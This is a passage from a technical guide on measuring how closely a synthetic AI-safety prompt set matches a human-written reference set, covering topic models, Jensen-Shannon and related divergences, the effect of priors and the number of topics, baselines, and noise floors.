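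A model fitted to the reference set has no topic for a subject that appears only in the synthetic set. If none of the human prompts mention stalking, for example, LDA drops any stalking-related words that are missing from its vocabulary and assigns a prompt's remaining words to the existing topics that fit them best. If none of a prompt's words are in the vocabulary, n and n_k are both 0, and the formula gives every topic the same share, a/(Ka) = 1/K.

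This design is better at finding subjects that are missing from the synthetic set, so it is a reasonable way to check coverage. If a missing subject has its own topic in the reference set, that topic's share of the synthetic set will be low. Fitting a second model to the synthetic set and applying it to the reference set would help find subjects that appear only in the synthetic set.

A developer can also fit a separate model to each set and then match the topics by their content. *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* does this with BERTopic. The researchers represented each topic as a vector, paired real and synthetic topics greedily, and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity reached 0.7. In posts about the 2022 US midterm elections, 30, 27 and 32 real topics had no match in the synthetic data from the three language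 models.

Those counts depend on the threshold. One of the largest real topics had the top words "election", "ballots" and "ballot", while one of GPT-4o's had "mailin", "ballot" and "absentee". These two would be paired only under a loose threshold. Lists of the largest topics can also mislead. A topic about Ukraine and Russia was among the five largest in the real posts but in none of the synthetic top fives, though the researchers note that such themes also occurred in all the synthetic datasets, less often.

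*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) also found very little overlap between separate fits. It audits a dataset that Anthropic released for training models to be helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts for both portions. For one they asked a model for help, and for the other they tried to provoke harmful responses. BERTopic found cooking, history and holidays in the helpful portion, and digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the harmless one. The only shared topic consisted of words like "human", "assistant", "want" and "help", which reflect the conversation format more than any subject. The crowdworkers' instructions explain the lack of shared topics well enough, and since people wrote both portions for the same project, such a lack is clearly not a sign of machine authorship.

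Finally, a developer can use a topic model or classifier built from other data. For example, *Towards Realistic Synthetic User-Generated Content* uses a Google classifier with a fixed list of categories such as "/News/Politics" and "/Health/Public Health". The researchers had used a language model to extract topics when generating their discussions, and they wanted an evaluation that didn't depend on the same process. A fixed classifier also applies the same categories to every comparison. On Reddit data, topic similarity was 0.76 between real threads and other real threads, and 0.65 to 0.71 between synthetic and real ones.

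An outside model can be badly wrong about specialised text, though. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a topic model trained on Wikipedia assigned a clinical note about a nine-year-old girl with a swollen jaw to a topic whose keywords included "fossil", "paleontology" and "dinosaur". That model also had 1,827 topics, which was a lot even for their collection of 28,846 abstracts (about 16 per topic, with many topics empty). With that many topics, two random halves of a 500-prompt safety set could look quite different. A coarse classifier has the opposite weakness. If it puts requests for help with an eating disorder and requests for vaccine advice under "health", it will miss a large change in the balance between them.

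### What ten words can tell a topic model

LDA learns topics from which words appear together in the same text, and short prompts contain few pairs of words. A text of n words has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs falls much faster than the length of the text. A 200-word article has 19,900 pairs, while a ten-word prompt has 45, less than a four-hundredth as many.

Removing stop words makes this worse. "Can I drink while taking antibiotics?" becomes "drink", "taking" and "antibiotics", which leaves three word pairs. If "amoxicillin" appears only twice in the whole collection, the model has almost no evidence connecting it with "antibiotics", and the advantage over TF-IDF in the opening example disappears.

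The estimate for a single prompt is also unstable. With 20 topics and a prior weight of 0.1 on each, if all the words in a ten-word prompt belong to one topic, that topic's share is 10.1/12 = 84%. If one word moves to another topic, the share drops to 9.1/12 = 76%. Changes of this size are routine because the assignments are partly random. In a 200-word text, moving one word would change the share by half a percentage point.

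Averaging over a set removes much of this randomness, so the topic proportions for 1,000 prompts are more reliable than those for a single prompt. An average over 50 prompts is much noisier than one over 1,000. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors. If the model has merged eating disorders and general nutrition into one topic, the error affects every prompt about either subject.

One workaround is to combine related prompts, such as all those with the same harm label, into longer documents before fitting the model. This creates many more pairs of words that occur in the same document, but it also builds the grouping into the model's input. If the labels were part of the instructions for generating the synthetic set, the topics will partly reproduce the developer's categories.

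### The number of topics, the seed and preprocessing

The developer has to choose K before fitting, and there is often no single correct value. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, tested topic models on summaries of bills from the US Congress. The bills are labeled at two levels, with 21 broad topics and 112 narrower ones. Either number could be the right K, depending on what someone wants to know about the bills.

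The number of topics, K, affects how similar two prompt sets appear. Suppose the reference set is 30% self-harm and 20% eating disorders, while the synthetic set is 10% self-harm and 40% eating disorders. The difference is obvious if each subject has its own topic, but if K is small and both fall under "mental health", that topic's share is 50% in each set and the difference disappears. With K = 1, any two sets agree perfectly. With 100 topics and 50 reference prompts, there is an average of half a prompt per topic, so even two halves of the reference set would look different.

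A developer who tries several values of K and reports the one with the best agreement has therefore learned very little. It would be better to choose K in advance and state why, or to report results for a range of values.

The random seed determines the initial assignments and the later draws. Different seeds can lead to different topics, particularly when the topics overlap or there is little data. Fixing the seed lets other people reproduce the result exactly because they get the same random draws, but it doesn't show that another seed would have given similar topics. The developer should therefore repeat the whole comparison with many seeds and report how much the results vary.

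The preprocessing choices that affect TF-IDF also affect the topics that LDA finds. Format labels can form their own topic, as they apparently did in the audit of Anthropic's dataset. Dropping rare words can remove the terms that would define a small topic. Shuffling the texts can also change the topics, although in theory their order should make no difference.

### Repeatable topics and correct topics

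Getting similar topics from many seeds doesn't show that the topics are right. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial texts, because real texts don't come with a known set of true topics.

The experiment used ten topics defined over a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It had 50 collections, each with 1,000 documents of 100 to 300 words, all generated from the same topics by the process LDA assumes. LDA was fitted to each collection 50 times with different seeds, giving 2,500 fits for each value of K, the number of topics to fit. K ranged from 5 to 20. The experiment was repeated with five kinds of topic, ranging from completely separate vocabularies to heavy overlap.

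The researchers then compared the fitted topics with each other and, where K was 10, with the true ones. They used three measures of similarity, all running from 0 to 1. One was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the full lists of word probabilities. The other two looked at only the ten most probable words in each topic: Jaccard similarity, which measures the overlap between two lists, and rank-biased overlap, which also takes account of the order. They combined the mean and the variance of the similarity scores into an instability score:

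Instability = √((mean − 1)² + variance²), averaged over the 50 collections

A score of 0 means perfect and constant agreement. The variance usually has little effect on the score. For example, with a mean similarity of 0.8 and a variance of 0.01, the score is 0.2002, close to the 0.2 given by 1 minus the mean.

Topics from repeated LDA fits generally resembled each other more than they resembled the true topics. The gap was large for all five kinds of topic when the comparison used full word probabilities. The main exception came from comparing top-ten word lists for topics with completely separate vocabularies, where the fitted lists matched the true ones at least as well as they matched each other. This exception is hard to interpret because, as the paper describes the set-up, each of those topics had 100 equally probable words, so there was no true top ten to recover.

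Part of the gap is unavoidable. All 50 fits to a collection use the same documents, so they share the chance variation from generating those documents. Even a perfect fitting method would produce results that agreed more with each other than with the truth. The result is therefore weaker evidence against LDA, but the practical concern is stronger, because a developer with 50 human-written prompts has one small sample and no way to average out its chance variation. The simulated documents were also 10 to 30 times as long as a ten-word prompt, and they probably matched LDA's assumptions better than real prompts would. They did not match exactly, because three of the five kinds of topic lacked the Dirichlet form that LDA assumes, and the researchers later replaced some words so that every word in the vocabulary appeared.

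Magsarjav and colleagues compared only the topics' word probabilities. They didn't compare the documents' topic proportions, which a comparison of prompt sets uses. The word probabilities could change a little without changing the proportions much, or the reverse.

The study's results also give some guidance on choosing K. Instability tended to dip or level off near the true value of 10, except where neighbouring topics overlapped most. Choosing K by topic coherence, a popular alternative that measures how strongly a topic's top words are associated, gave the true value when the topics' vocabularies were separate but generally gave smaller values when topics overlapped.

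On real data, the three measures could have justified quite different choices of K. The researchers used 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of more than 18,000 online posts in 20 categories, and tried values of K from 13 to 28. The top-ten lists were most repeatable near 20 topics. The full word probabilities were most repeatable at 13, the lowest value tried, and coherence kept rising past 20 before levelling off.

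### Short-text and embedding-based topic models

Some topic models make assumptions that suit short texts better than LDA's do. *Pseudo-document simulation for comparing LDA, GSDMM and GPM topic models* evaluates two of them, GSDMM and GPM, on tweets. GSDMM assigns each text to a single topic, so the words in a ten-word prompt are used together to choose one topic instead of each getting its own. This assumption is sensible for "How do I hide my drinking?" but less so for a message about a breakup, a lost job and self-harm. GSDMM still learns only from the words in the collection, so it can't connect "amoxicillin" with "antibiotics" if they never occur in similar prompts.

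BERTopic addresses that problem by using embeddings, which reflect what a neural network has learned from a much larger body of text. It converts each prompt into an embedding, reduces the number of dimensions, groups nearby prompts into clusters, and uses class-based TF-IDF to find keywords for each cluster. The two questions about alcohol and antibiotics should have similar embeddings even if no other prompt mentions either drug. But the developer must still choose settings that affect the number of clusters, and the clustering method can leave some prompts out of every cluster. Unusual prompts are the most likely to be left out, which is a problem when checking whether a synthetic set covers rare cases.

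Developers can also ask a language model to find the topics. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Topic Modeling*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2024) compared several approaches on tweets, news and Stack Overflow posts, running each five times. The table shows the results for tweets with 15 topics. Diversity is 1 when no two topics share a word, and coverage is the share of tweets that contain at least one topic word, with five words per topic.

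| Method | Coherence | Diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.401 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| BERTopic | 0.537 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| GPT-4, subsets processed in parallel | 0.576 | 0.971 | 0.402 |

LDA's topics were the least coherent and often repeated each other's words, but those words occurred in the largest share of the tweets. Common words raise this kind of coverage, so LDA's lead may partly reflect vaguer topics. Still, readable topics can leave out much of the data, and Doi and colleagues suspected that the language models were taking shortcuts by describing only part of the collection. Newer methods weren't always more coherent. TSCTM, a neural topic model, was less coherent than LDA in five of the six combinations of dataset and number of topics.

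LDA has performed fairly well on longer texts. Li and colleagues compared the models' groupings with known labels using normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. On the congressional bills, LDA scored 0.47 and TopicGPT, which prompts a language model to propose and merge topics, scored 0.42. On 2,000 machine-written summaries of science fiction stories, LDA scored 0.56 and TopicGPT 0.18. LDA also produced better groupings than BERTopic in simulated tests. These results may not carry over to safety sets, because a bill summary gives LDA far more words to analyse than a ten-word prompt does.

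Choosing K remains a problem even when a language model decides how many topics there are. The science fiction summaries came from 16 themes, but TopicGPT found 4 topics in them, and LLooM, another method that uses a language model, found 269. On the bills, the number of topics depended on the model used. The TopicGPT procedure produced 73 with a GPT model, 118 with LLaMA-2-70B and 317 with Mistral-7B. These models are old, and current ones may do better.

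The best groupings overall came from a method in which users read selected documents, accepted or rewrote topic labels that a language model suggested, and labelled about 50 documents each. A classifier that used LDA's topic proportions as part of its input then labelled the rest. The method scored 0.54 on the bills and 0.69 on the stories. Many reference sets contain only about 50 human-written prompts, so a developer could reasonably label all of them by hand.

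## How is the difference between two topic distributions measured?

A topic model gives each prompt set a list of topic shares, and the developer compares the two lists. Suppose a model with three topics (medicines, alcohol and self-harm) gives the shares P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the reference set and Q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the synthetic set. A tenth of the synthetic set would have to move from medicines to self-harm for the two lists to match. Papers usually report a divergence rather than this fraction, and these two lists can have a "similarity" of 0.98 or 0.88, depending on the formula.

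### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Most of the common measures build on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pₖ × log(pₖ / qₖ), summed over every topic k

For each topic, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares and weights it by the topic's share in P. The result is in bits for base-2 logarithms and in nats for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

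In the example, medicines contribute 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.6) = −0.132, alcohol contributes 0, and self-harm contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) = 0.2, for a total of 0.068 bits. With the synthetic set first, KL(Q‖P) is 0.058 bits. The two directions differ because each uses a different set's shares as weights, so a developer who reports a KL divergence has to say which set came first.

KL divergence also handles missing topics poorly. If the synthetic shares were (0.6, 0.4, 0), the self-harm term would be 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0), which is infinite. In the other direction, self-harm would have a weight of 0 and drop out, leaving 0.324 bits. An infinite score does show that a topic is missing, but a missing topic with only one prompt would produce the same score.

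Some people replace the zero with a small constant. *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2021) objects that it is hard to choose the constant and to get everyone to use the same one. If the developer here replaces the zero with 0.001 and rescales the shares to add up to 1, KL(P‖Q) is 1.27 bits. Using 0.000001 instead raises it to 3.27 bits.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence and its square root

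The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each set with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Swapping P and Q doesn't change the JS divergence. In the example, M is (0.55, 0.3, 0.15), and the two KL divergences are 0.0143 and 0.0168 bits. Their average, the JS divergence, is 0.016 bits, or 0.011 nats. If the synthetic set had no self-harm prompts and its shares were (0.6, 0.4, 0), the JS divergence would be 0.108 bits.

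The score can't be infinite because M contains every topic that either set contains. An appendix to *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) proves that the maximum is 1 bit. A topic's share in M is at least half its share in P, so the ratio pₖ/mₖ is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. The same is true for Q.

Suppose someone flips a coin to choose one of the two sets, then draws a topic according to that set's shares. The JS divergence in bits is the average amount of information the topic gives about the coin flip. In the example, this is very little. A person who saw only the topic and made the best possible guess about the set would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% without seeing it.

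Many papers report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance. Unlike the divergence, it satisfies the triangle inequality: going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives an example where the divergence violates this inequality, with figures that match the distributions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The divergence between the first and the last is 1 bit, but the two steps through the middle one add up to only 0.62. With square roots, each step is 0.558, so the total is 1.12, more than the direct distance of 1. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced a close relative of this distance.

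The triangle inequality helps a developer who revises a synthetic set several times. If the first version is within 0.1 of the reference set and the second is within 0.1 of the first, the second is within 0.2 of the reference set, a bound that divergences do not guarantee.

### Hellinger distance

The Hellinger distance uses square roots of the shares instead of logarithms:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√pₖ − √qₖ)²)

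Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality, and doesn't require choosing a logarithm base. A tutorial for Gensim, a Python library for topic models, includes Hellinger distance and KL divergence among its tools for comparing LDA topic distributions.

In the example, the Hellinger distance and the JS distance with natural logarithms are both 0.104. The two measures give nearly the same result whenever the distributions are close.

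### One difference, several scores

The table shows the results for the three-topic example. The last column shows the "similarity" a developer would get by subtracting each score from 1.

| Measure | Score | 1 − score |
|---|---|---|
| JS divergence, natural logarithm | 0.011 | 0.99 |
| JS divergence, base 2 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| JS distance, natural logarithm | 0.104 | 0.90 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.104 | 0.90 |
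| JS distance, base 2 | 0.125 | 0.88 |

The distance is the square root of the divergence, so when the divergence is between 0 and 1, the distance is larger. Subtracting the distance from 1 therefore gives a lower similarity than subtracting the divergence. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, the divergence of 0.203 bits gives a similarity of 0.80, while the distance of 0.451 gives 0.55.

The names don't reliably identify the measure. Magsarjav and colleagues use "JSD" for the distance. Hu and colleagues use it for the divergence. Their definition doesn't give the base of the logarithm, and their statement that the distance lies between 0 and 1 is true both for base 2, where the maximum is 1, and for natural logarithms, where it is about 0.83.

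Jensen-Shannon results can also depend on the software used. The *jensenshannon* function in SciPy, a popular Python library, returns the distance and uses natural logarithms unless the user sets another base. Its manual gives the result for (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) as 0.4645, whereas the base-2 distance is 0.558. A user of another package reported on GitHub that its Jensen-Shannon "distance" was the divergence. If so, anyone comparing its results with SciPy's would first need to take their square root.

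A developer should state which divergence or distance the score is, the base of its logarithm, and how many topics (K) the model had. The first two let readers convert between divergences and distances and between bits and nats, but readers can't work out what the score would have been with a different K.

### How the prior shrinks the score

The prior weight a can affect the score more than the choice of formula does. If LDA assigns nₖ of a prompt's n words to topic k, it estimates the topic's share as (nₖ + a)/(n + Ka), where K is the number of topics.

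Suppose every prompt in the reference set is about topic 1 and every prompt in the synthetic set is about topic 2. Each prompt has eight words left after stop-word removal, the model has 20 topics, and it assigns every word to the right topic with certainty. The sets have no topic in common, so the true divergence is 1 bit.

One common rule sets a to 50/K, which is 2.5 here. The model then adds 20 × 2.5 = 50 imaginary words to the eight real ones. Topic 1 gets an estimated share of 10.5/58 = 18.1% in the reference set, and each of the other 19 topics gets 2.5/58 = 4.3%. The synthetic set has the same shares with topics 1 and 2 swapped. The JS divergence between these estimates is only 0.07 bits, so two sets with nothing in common get a similarity of 0.93.

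Another common rule sets a to 1/K, which is 0.05. The model then adds only one imaginary word to each prompt, so the main topic's share is 8.05/9 = 89.4% and the divergence is 0.85 bits.

scikit-learn's *sklearn.decomposition.LatentDirichletAllocation* uses the 1/K rule by default, while SAP's *LatentDirichletAllocation*, a function in a commercial database library, defaults to 50/K. Two developers could therefore compare the same prompt sets with default settings and reach opposite conclusions.

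The table shows the same calculations for other cases. In the second row, each prompt has a single topic, with one set spread evenly over ten topics and the other over the remaining ten. The true divergence is 1 bit in every row.

| Two sets with no topic in common, K = 20 | a = 2.5 | a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One topic per set, 8 words per prompt | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Ten topics per set, 8 words per prompt | 0.01 | 0.69 |
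| One topic per set, 200 words per prompt | 0.74 | 0.99 |

The 50/K rule distorts the estimates much less for long documents, where 50 imaginary words are a small part of the total. With eight-word prompts, they make up 86% of each estimate, and that 86% is spread evenly over the same 20 topics in both sets. *Spread Divergence* (2018) proves more generally that applying the same random noise to two distributions can't increase the divergence between them, and usually increases their overlap.

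A developer can avoid most of this by comparing the shares of assigned words, nₖ/n, without the prior. This gives the correct value of 1 bit in every case in the table. In a real fit, the prior also influences which topic each word gets, so leaving it out of the final formula doesn't fully remove its effect. It also helps to calculate the highest divergence that the chosen settings allow, because a divergence of 0.02 bits is much weaker evidence of similarity if the maximum is 0.07 bits than if it is 1 bit.

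Another software default can partly undo the effect. According to a comment in the source code of Topik, a topic-modelling package built on Gensim, Gensim leaves out any topic with a weight below 0.01 in a document unless the user changes the setting. With a = 0.05 and eight words, the topics with no words each have a share of 0.0056, so Gensim would drop them all. If the developer filled the gaps with zeros, SciPy would rescale the remaining shares to add up to 1, the divergence in the one-topic example would rise from 0.85 to 1, and the KL divergence would become infinite.

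### What averaging hides

A set's topic proportions are averages over its prompts, so very different sets can have the same proportions. Suppose every prompt in the reference set is half about alcohol and half about self-harm, such as a message from someone who drinks and then hurts themselves. In the synthetic set, half the prompts are entirely about alcohol and the rest are entirely about self-harm. Both sets average (0.5, 0.5), so every measure in this section gives a difference of 0.

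The synthetic set contains no prompts that combine the two problems, although such prompts might be the hardest for a target model to handle well. A generator given one harm category at a time could easily produce a set like this.

Comparing individual prompts reveals the difference. Each human-written prompt has the proportions (0.5, 0.5), while the nearest synthetic prompt has (1, 0) or (0, 1). The base-2 JS distance between them is 0.558. A simpler check is to calculate the percentage of prompts in which two or more topics each have a substantial share. It is 100% for the human-written set and 0% for the synthetic set. Both checks depend on topic estimates for single prompts, which are noisy when prompts are short.

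The developer also has to choose between pooling all the words in a set and averaging the prompts' topic shares. Pooling gives long prompts more influence, as it does with TF-IDF. Averaging counts each prompt equally, as a failure rate does, so it is usually the better match for a safety test.

### Why merging topics can't raise the divergence

Merging two topics adds their shares together, which lowers the divergence or leaves it unchanged. In the three-topic example, the divergence is 0.016 bits. Merging medicines with alcohol lowers it to 0.014, and merging alcohol with self-harm instead lowers it to 0.007. Merging medicines with self-harm gives (0.7, 0.3) for both sets, so the divergence is 0 even though the synthetic set has half the human set's share of self-harm prompts.

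The reason is that merging throws away information. Anyone who can see the separate topics could choose to ignore the distinction between two of them, so seeing only the merged topic can't make it easier to tell which set a prompt came from. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) calls this principle the data processing inequality. For two topics i and j, it follows from

(pᵢ + pⱼ) × log((pᵢ + pⱼ)/(mᵢ + mⱼ)) ≤ pᵢ × log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + pⱼ × log(pⱼ/mⱼ)

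The left side is the merged topic's contribution to KL(P‖M), and the right side is the contribution of the separate topics. The two sides are equal only if pᵢ/mᵢ = pⱼ/mⱼ, meaning both topics are over-represented or under-represented by the same factor. The same inequality applies to KL(Q‖M), so merging topics can't increase the JS divergence. Merging also can't increase the Hellinger distance.

This guarantee covers only merging the topics of one fitted model. A new LDA fit with 10 topics isn't a merged version of a fit with 20, so the divergence could occasionally be higher with 10. Still, broader groups tend to make sets look more alike. Hu and colleagues mention the same effect with MAUVE, a score that groups texts into clusters before comparing two collections. On the same dataset, fewer clusters lead to a higher score.

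Magsarjav and colleagues point out that merging several topics into a broader one may improve topic coherence while removing distinctions that matter to the research question. In a safety comparison, merging topics would also tend to increase the measured agreement between the sets, which is another reason to be cautious about using coherence to choose K, the number of topics.

### How a small score can hide a missing harm category

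Suppose ten of 1,000 human-written prompts ask about suicide methods, and the synthetic set has no such prompts but otherwise matches the human-written set's proportions. Even if the topic model classifies every prompt correctly, the JS divergence is only 0.005 bits. In general, omitting a small category adds about half its share of the human-written prompts to the divergence in bits.

A much less worrying difference between two sets could produce nearly the same score. If one set were split evenly between two common topics and the other 58% to 42%, the divergence would be 0.0047 bits. The score depends on the topics' shares, not on how much harm a bad response could do.

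The JS divergence gives extra weight to changes in small topics. In the three-topic example, medicines and self-harm both change by ten percentage points, but self-harm accounts for 79% of the score because its share halves. But this extra weight isn't enough to make a category with a 1% share stand out.

An overall average can hide large differences as well as rare ones. Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026), in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write responses to 14 questions from a US health survey, for Colorado and Mississippi. The average JS divergence from the real responses was 0.031 bits. The divergence was 0.000 for sex but 0.129 for health insurance, and GPT-4.1's health insurance responses for Mississippi reached 0.178. Both models greatly underestimated the share of people without health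 insurance, which would be a serious error for somebody planning health services.

A developer comparing prompt sets can likewise list each topic's share in both sets and check the severe categories one by one. This works only if the severe category has its own topic and the prior is small. With a = 2.5, K = 20 and eight words per prompt, the suicide-methods topic would have estimated shares of 4.4% in the reference set and 4.3% in the synthetic set, even though the synthetic set contains no such prompts.

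## What score counts as similar?

TF-IDF cosine and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence both depend on the settings of the measure, how varied the prompts are, and how many there are. A cosine of 0.80 or a JS divergence of 0.02 bits therefore doesn't show by itself that two prompt sets are similar. A developer can interpret a score only by comparing it with baselines from the same procedure and with the difference chance alone would produce.

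### Why a cut-off doesn't carry over

*Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (Mori, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,120 posts that GPT-3 wrote about stress and depression with 2,607 survey responses from psychiatric patients. Eight topics, including work and health, appeared in both sets. For each topic, the researchers averaged the embeddings of its keywords in each set and took the cosine between the two averages. The health keywords scored 0.85, but two sets of random words scored 0.75. On a scale where random words are 0 and a perfect match is 1, health would score 0.40 and family, with a cosine of 0.78, would score 0.12.

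Random words can score this high because averaging cancels out what is particular to each word and leaves what all the vectors have in common. If any two unrelated words had a cosine of 0.09, the averages of two 30-word lists would have a cosine of about 0.75. With five words per list, it would be about 0.33, so the baseline also depends on the number of keywords.

These cosines also cover only the topics that the two sets shared. The scores were therefore unaffected by the absence of suicide and self-harm from the GPT-3 posts, although both topics tend to come up when real people write about depression.

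In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026), three reviewers and GPT-4o wrote questions about the same 25 abstracts of medical reviews. The average cosine between the sentence embeddings of a human question and a GPT-4o question was 0.76. As baselines, the researchers compared GPT-4o's questions with each other at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. These pairs scored 0.91 at temperature 1 and 0.70 at temperature 2.

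A score of 0.76 looks low compared with the first of those baselines and fairly high compared with the second. The similarity between different reviewers' questions about the same abstract would have been a better baseline than either, because it would show how much such questions normally vary.

A cosine of 0.76 is therefore about the score for random words in one study and for questions about the same abstract in the other. Both studies used embeddings, so these figures don't apply to TF-IDF, but word counts have the same problem. *Using Word Frequency Lists to Measure Corpus Homogeneity and Similarity between Corpora* (Kilgarriff, 1997) compared 200,000-word samples of British publications using a chi-squared score for differences in word frequency, where higher scores mean less similar texts.

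The Daily Mirror, a tabloid newspaper, and The Face, a fashion magazine, scored 7.76. Two random halves of the British Medical Journal scored 8.08, so a fixed cut-off would treat the journal as less similar to itself than the newspaper is to the magazine. But 8.08 is ordinary variation for the journal, and 7.76 is a large difference for the Mirror and The Face because their own halves scored only 2.47 and 3.43. The Guardian and the Independent scored 4.11, between the scores for their own halves (3.92 and 4.44), so on this measure they were as alike as two samples of one newspaper.

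### Four baselines for a synthetic prompt set

A safety developer can compute four baselines the same way as the main score. The cosines below are invented to show how to read such scores.

| Sets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of the reference set | 0.88 |
| **Synthetic set and reference set** | **0.80** |
| Trivial set built from category names and reference set | 0.78 |
| Second human-written set on the same harms and reference set | 0.70 |
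| Human-written set on different harms and reference set | 0.45 |

The similarity between the two halves of the reference set, 0.88, is a practical ceiling because the same people wrote both halves for the same purpose. A synthetic set with that score would be as close to the reference set as more prompts of the same kind. A score well above 0.88 would suggest that the generator had copied reference prompts.

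The set on different harms shows how much of the score comes from wording that safety prompts share regardless of subject, such as "how do I". The synthetic set scores far higher than that set, so it has at least some of the right vocabulary. If it scored close to 0.45, the developer would have no evidence that it does.

The second human-written set shows how much two groups of people differ when they write about the same harms. A synthetic set that scored well below it would be less like the reference set than other people's prompts are. In this example the synthetic set scores higher, which isn't necessarily a good sign, because generators are often given some of the reference prompts as examples and the second group of people was not. *Towards Realistic Synthetic User-Generated Content* used a similar baseline when it compared real Reddit threads with other real threads.

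To make the trivial set, the developer puts each category name into a template such as "Tell me about self-harm" and repeats that prompt as often as the category occurs in the reference set. Nobody would accept the result as a safety test, yet it scores 0.78 in the example, so the synthetic set's 0.80 is very weak evidence that the synthetic prompts are any better. The trivial set might score higher than the synthetic set on a topic comparison, because the developer chose its proportions to match the reference set.

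These comparisons are fair only if the sets are the same size, because small samples of the same material usually look less alike than large ones. Half of a 50-prompt reference set is 25 prompts, so the developer should compare 25 reference prompts with 25 synthetic ones and average the similarity scores over many random draws.

It also helps to split the synthetic set in half and compare the halves, since Kilgarriff argues that a similarity score makes sense only alongside the internal variety of both collections. If the similarity were 0.98 between the synthetic halves and 0.88 between the reference halves, the synthetic set would be more uniform and might resemble only part of the reference set.

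For nearest-neighbour scores, the equivalent of splitting a set is comparing each prompt with all the others in its own set. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* to check how 150 human-written evaluation prompts related to their 2,546 training prompts. Raw cosines from their embedding model were all high, so they first subtracted the average training vector, which brought the typical score for a random pair down to about 0. The median evaluation prompt then had a cosine of 0.45 with its nearest training prompt, compared with 0.50 between a training prompt and its nearest neighbour. Given these two reference points, 0.45 is quite close, though it would look poor without them.

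But the baseline can be misleading. One of the three teams that wrote the prompts had a baseline of 0.72, while its evaluation prompts scored 0.48. The gap arose because the team's training data repeated some questions in different words. Its evaluation prompts were about as close to the training data as the other teams' were.

### How much topic divergence chance produces

Two sets from the same source almost never have identical topic shares. Suppose each prompt has exactly one of K topics, and a single source produces both sets of n prompts, with probability πₖ for topic k. Call the observed shares pₖ and qₖ. When they are close, the JS divergence in nats is approximately

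JS ≈ ⅛ × Σ (pₖ − qₖ)² / πₖ

This follows from a standard approximation, KL(P‖M) ≈ ½ Σ (pₖ − mₖ)² / mₖ. Because mₖ is the average of pₖ and qₖ, pₖ − mₖ is half of pₖ − qₖ, and squaring that half changes the leading factor from ½ to ⅛. The same holds for KL(Q‖M), and πₖ can replace mₖ because the two are close.

Each observed share has a variance of πₖ(1 − πₖ)/n. The expected squared difference between two independent shares is twice that, so

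expected JS ≈ ⅛ × Σ 2(1 − πₖ)/n = (K − 1)/(4n)

The last step works because the K probabilities add up to 1, so the terms (1 − πₖ) add up to K − 1.

With 20 topics and 100 prompts per set, this noise floor is 19/400 = 0.0475 nats, or 0.069 bits. That corresponds to a JS distance of 0.26, or a "similarity" of only 0.74, for two sets from the same source. With 1,000 prompts per set, the floor falls to 0.007 bits. Even then, a low divergence doesn't rule out a missing harm category, because leaving out one with a 1% share adds only about 0.005 bits.

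*Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) gives the whole distribution of the JS divergence for sets of m and n items. With K topics, the divergence is approximately ⅛(1/m + 1/n) times a chi-squared variable with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 topics and 100 prompts per set, it would exceed 0.109 bits about 5% of the time by chance.

Their formula also shows that enlarging the synthetic set has limited value. With 20 topics and 50 prompts in each set, the noise floor is 0.137 bits. Increasing the synthetic set to 5,000 prompts only halves it, to 0.069, because the noise from the 50 human-written prompts remains.

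These figures are rough for small sets. Karasan and Hekimoğlu, who study credit-risk models, want at least five expected items per category in each sample, and recommend at least 400 items per sample when using the chi-squared cut-offs. A sample of 100 prompts divided equally among twenty topics has five prompts per topic, which only just meets the first condition.

Real prompts also depart from the formula's assumptions. Prompts that mix several topics usually produce less noise than the formula predicts, and a strong prior in the topic model reduces it further. Near-duplicates increase the noise, since 1,000 prompts made from 100 ideas, each paraphrased ten times, produce about as much noise as 100 prompts.

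Word frequencies have a noise floor too. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives a bias in the JS divergence that grows with the number of different words and shrinks as the texts get longer. A vocabulary has far more words than a topic model has topics, so short texts can look very different by chance.

### The permutation test

A permutation test measures chance differences directly, without a formula for their distribution. If it made no difference which set a prompt came from, shuffling the set labels would produce scores like the real one. The steps for a divergence are:

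1. Calculate the divergence D between the reference set and the synthetic set.
2. Put all the prompts together, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the divergence between the two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, such as 9,999.
5. Count the shuffles with a divergence of at least D, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

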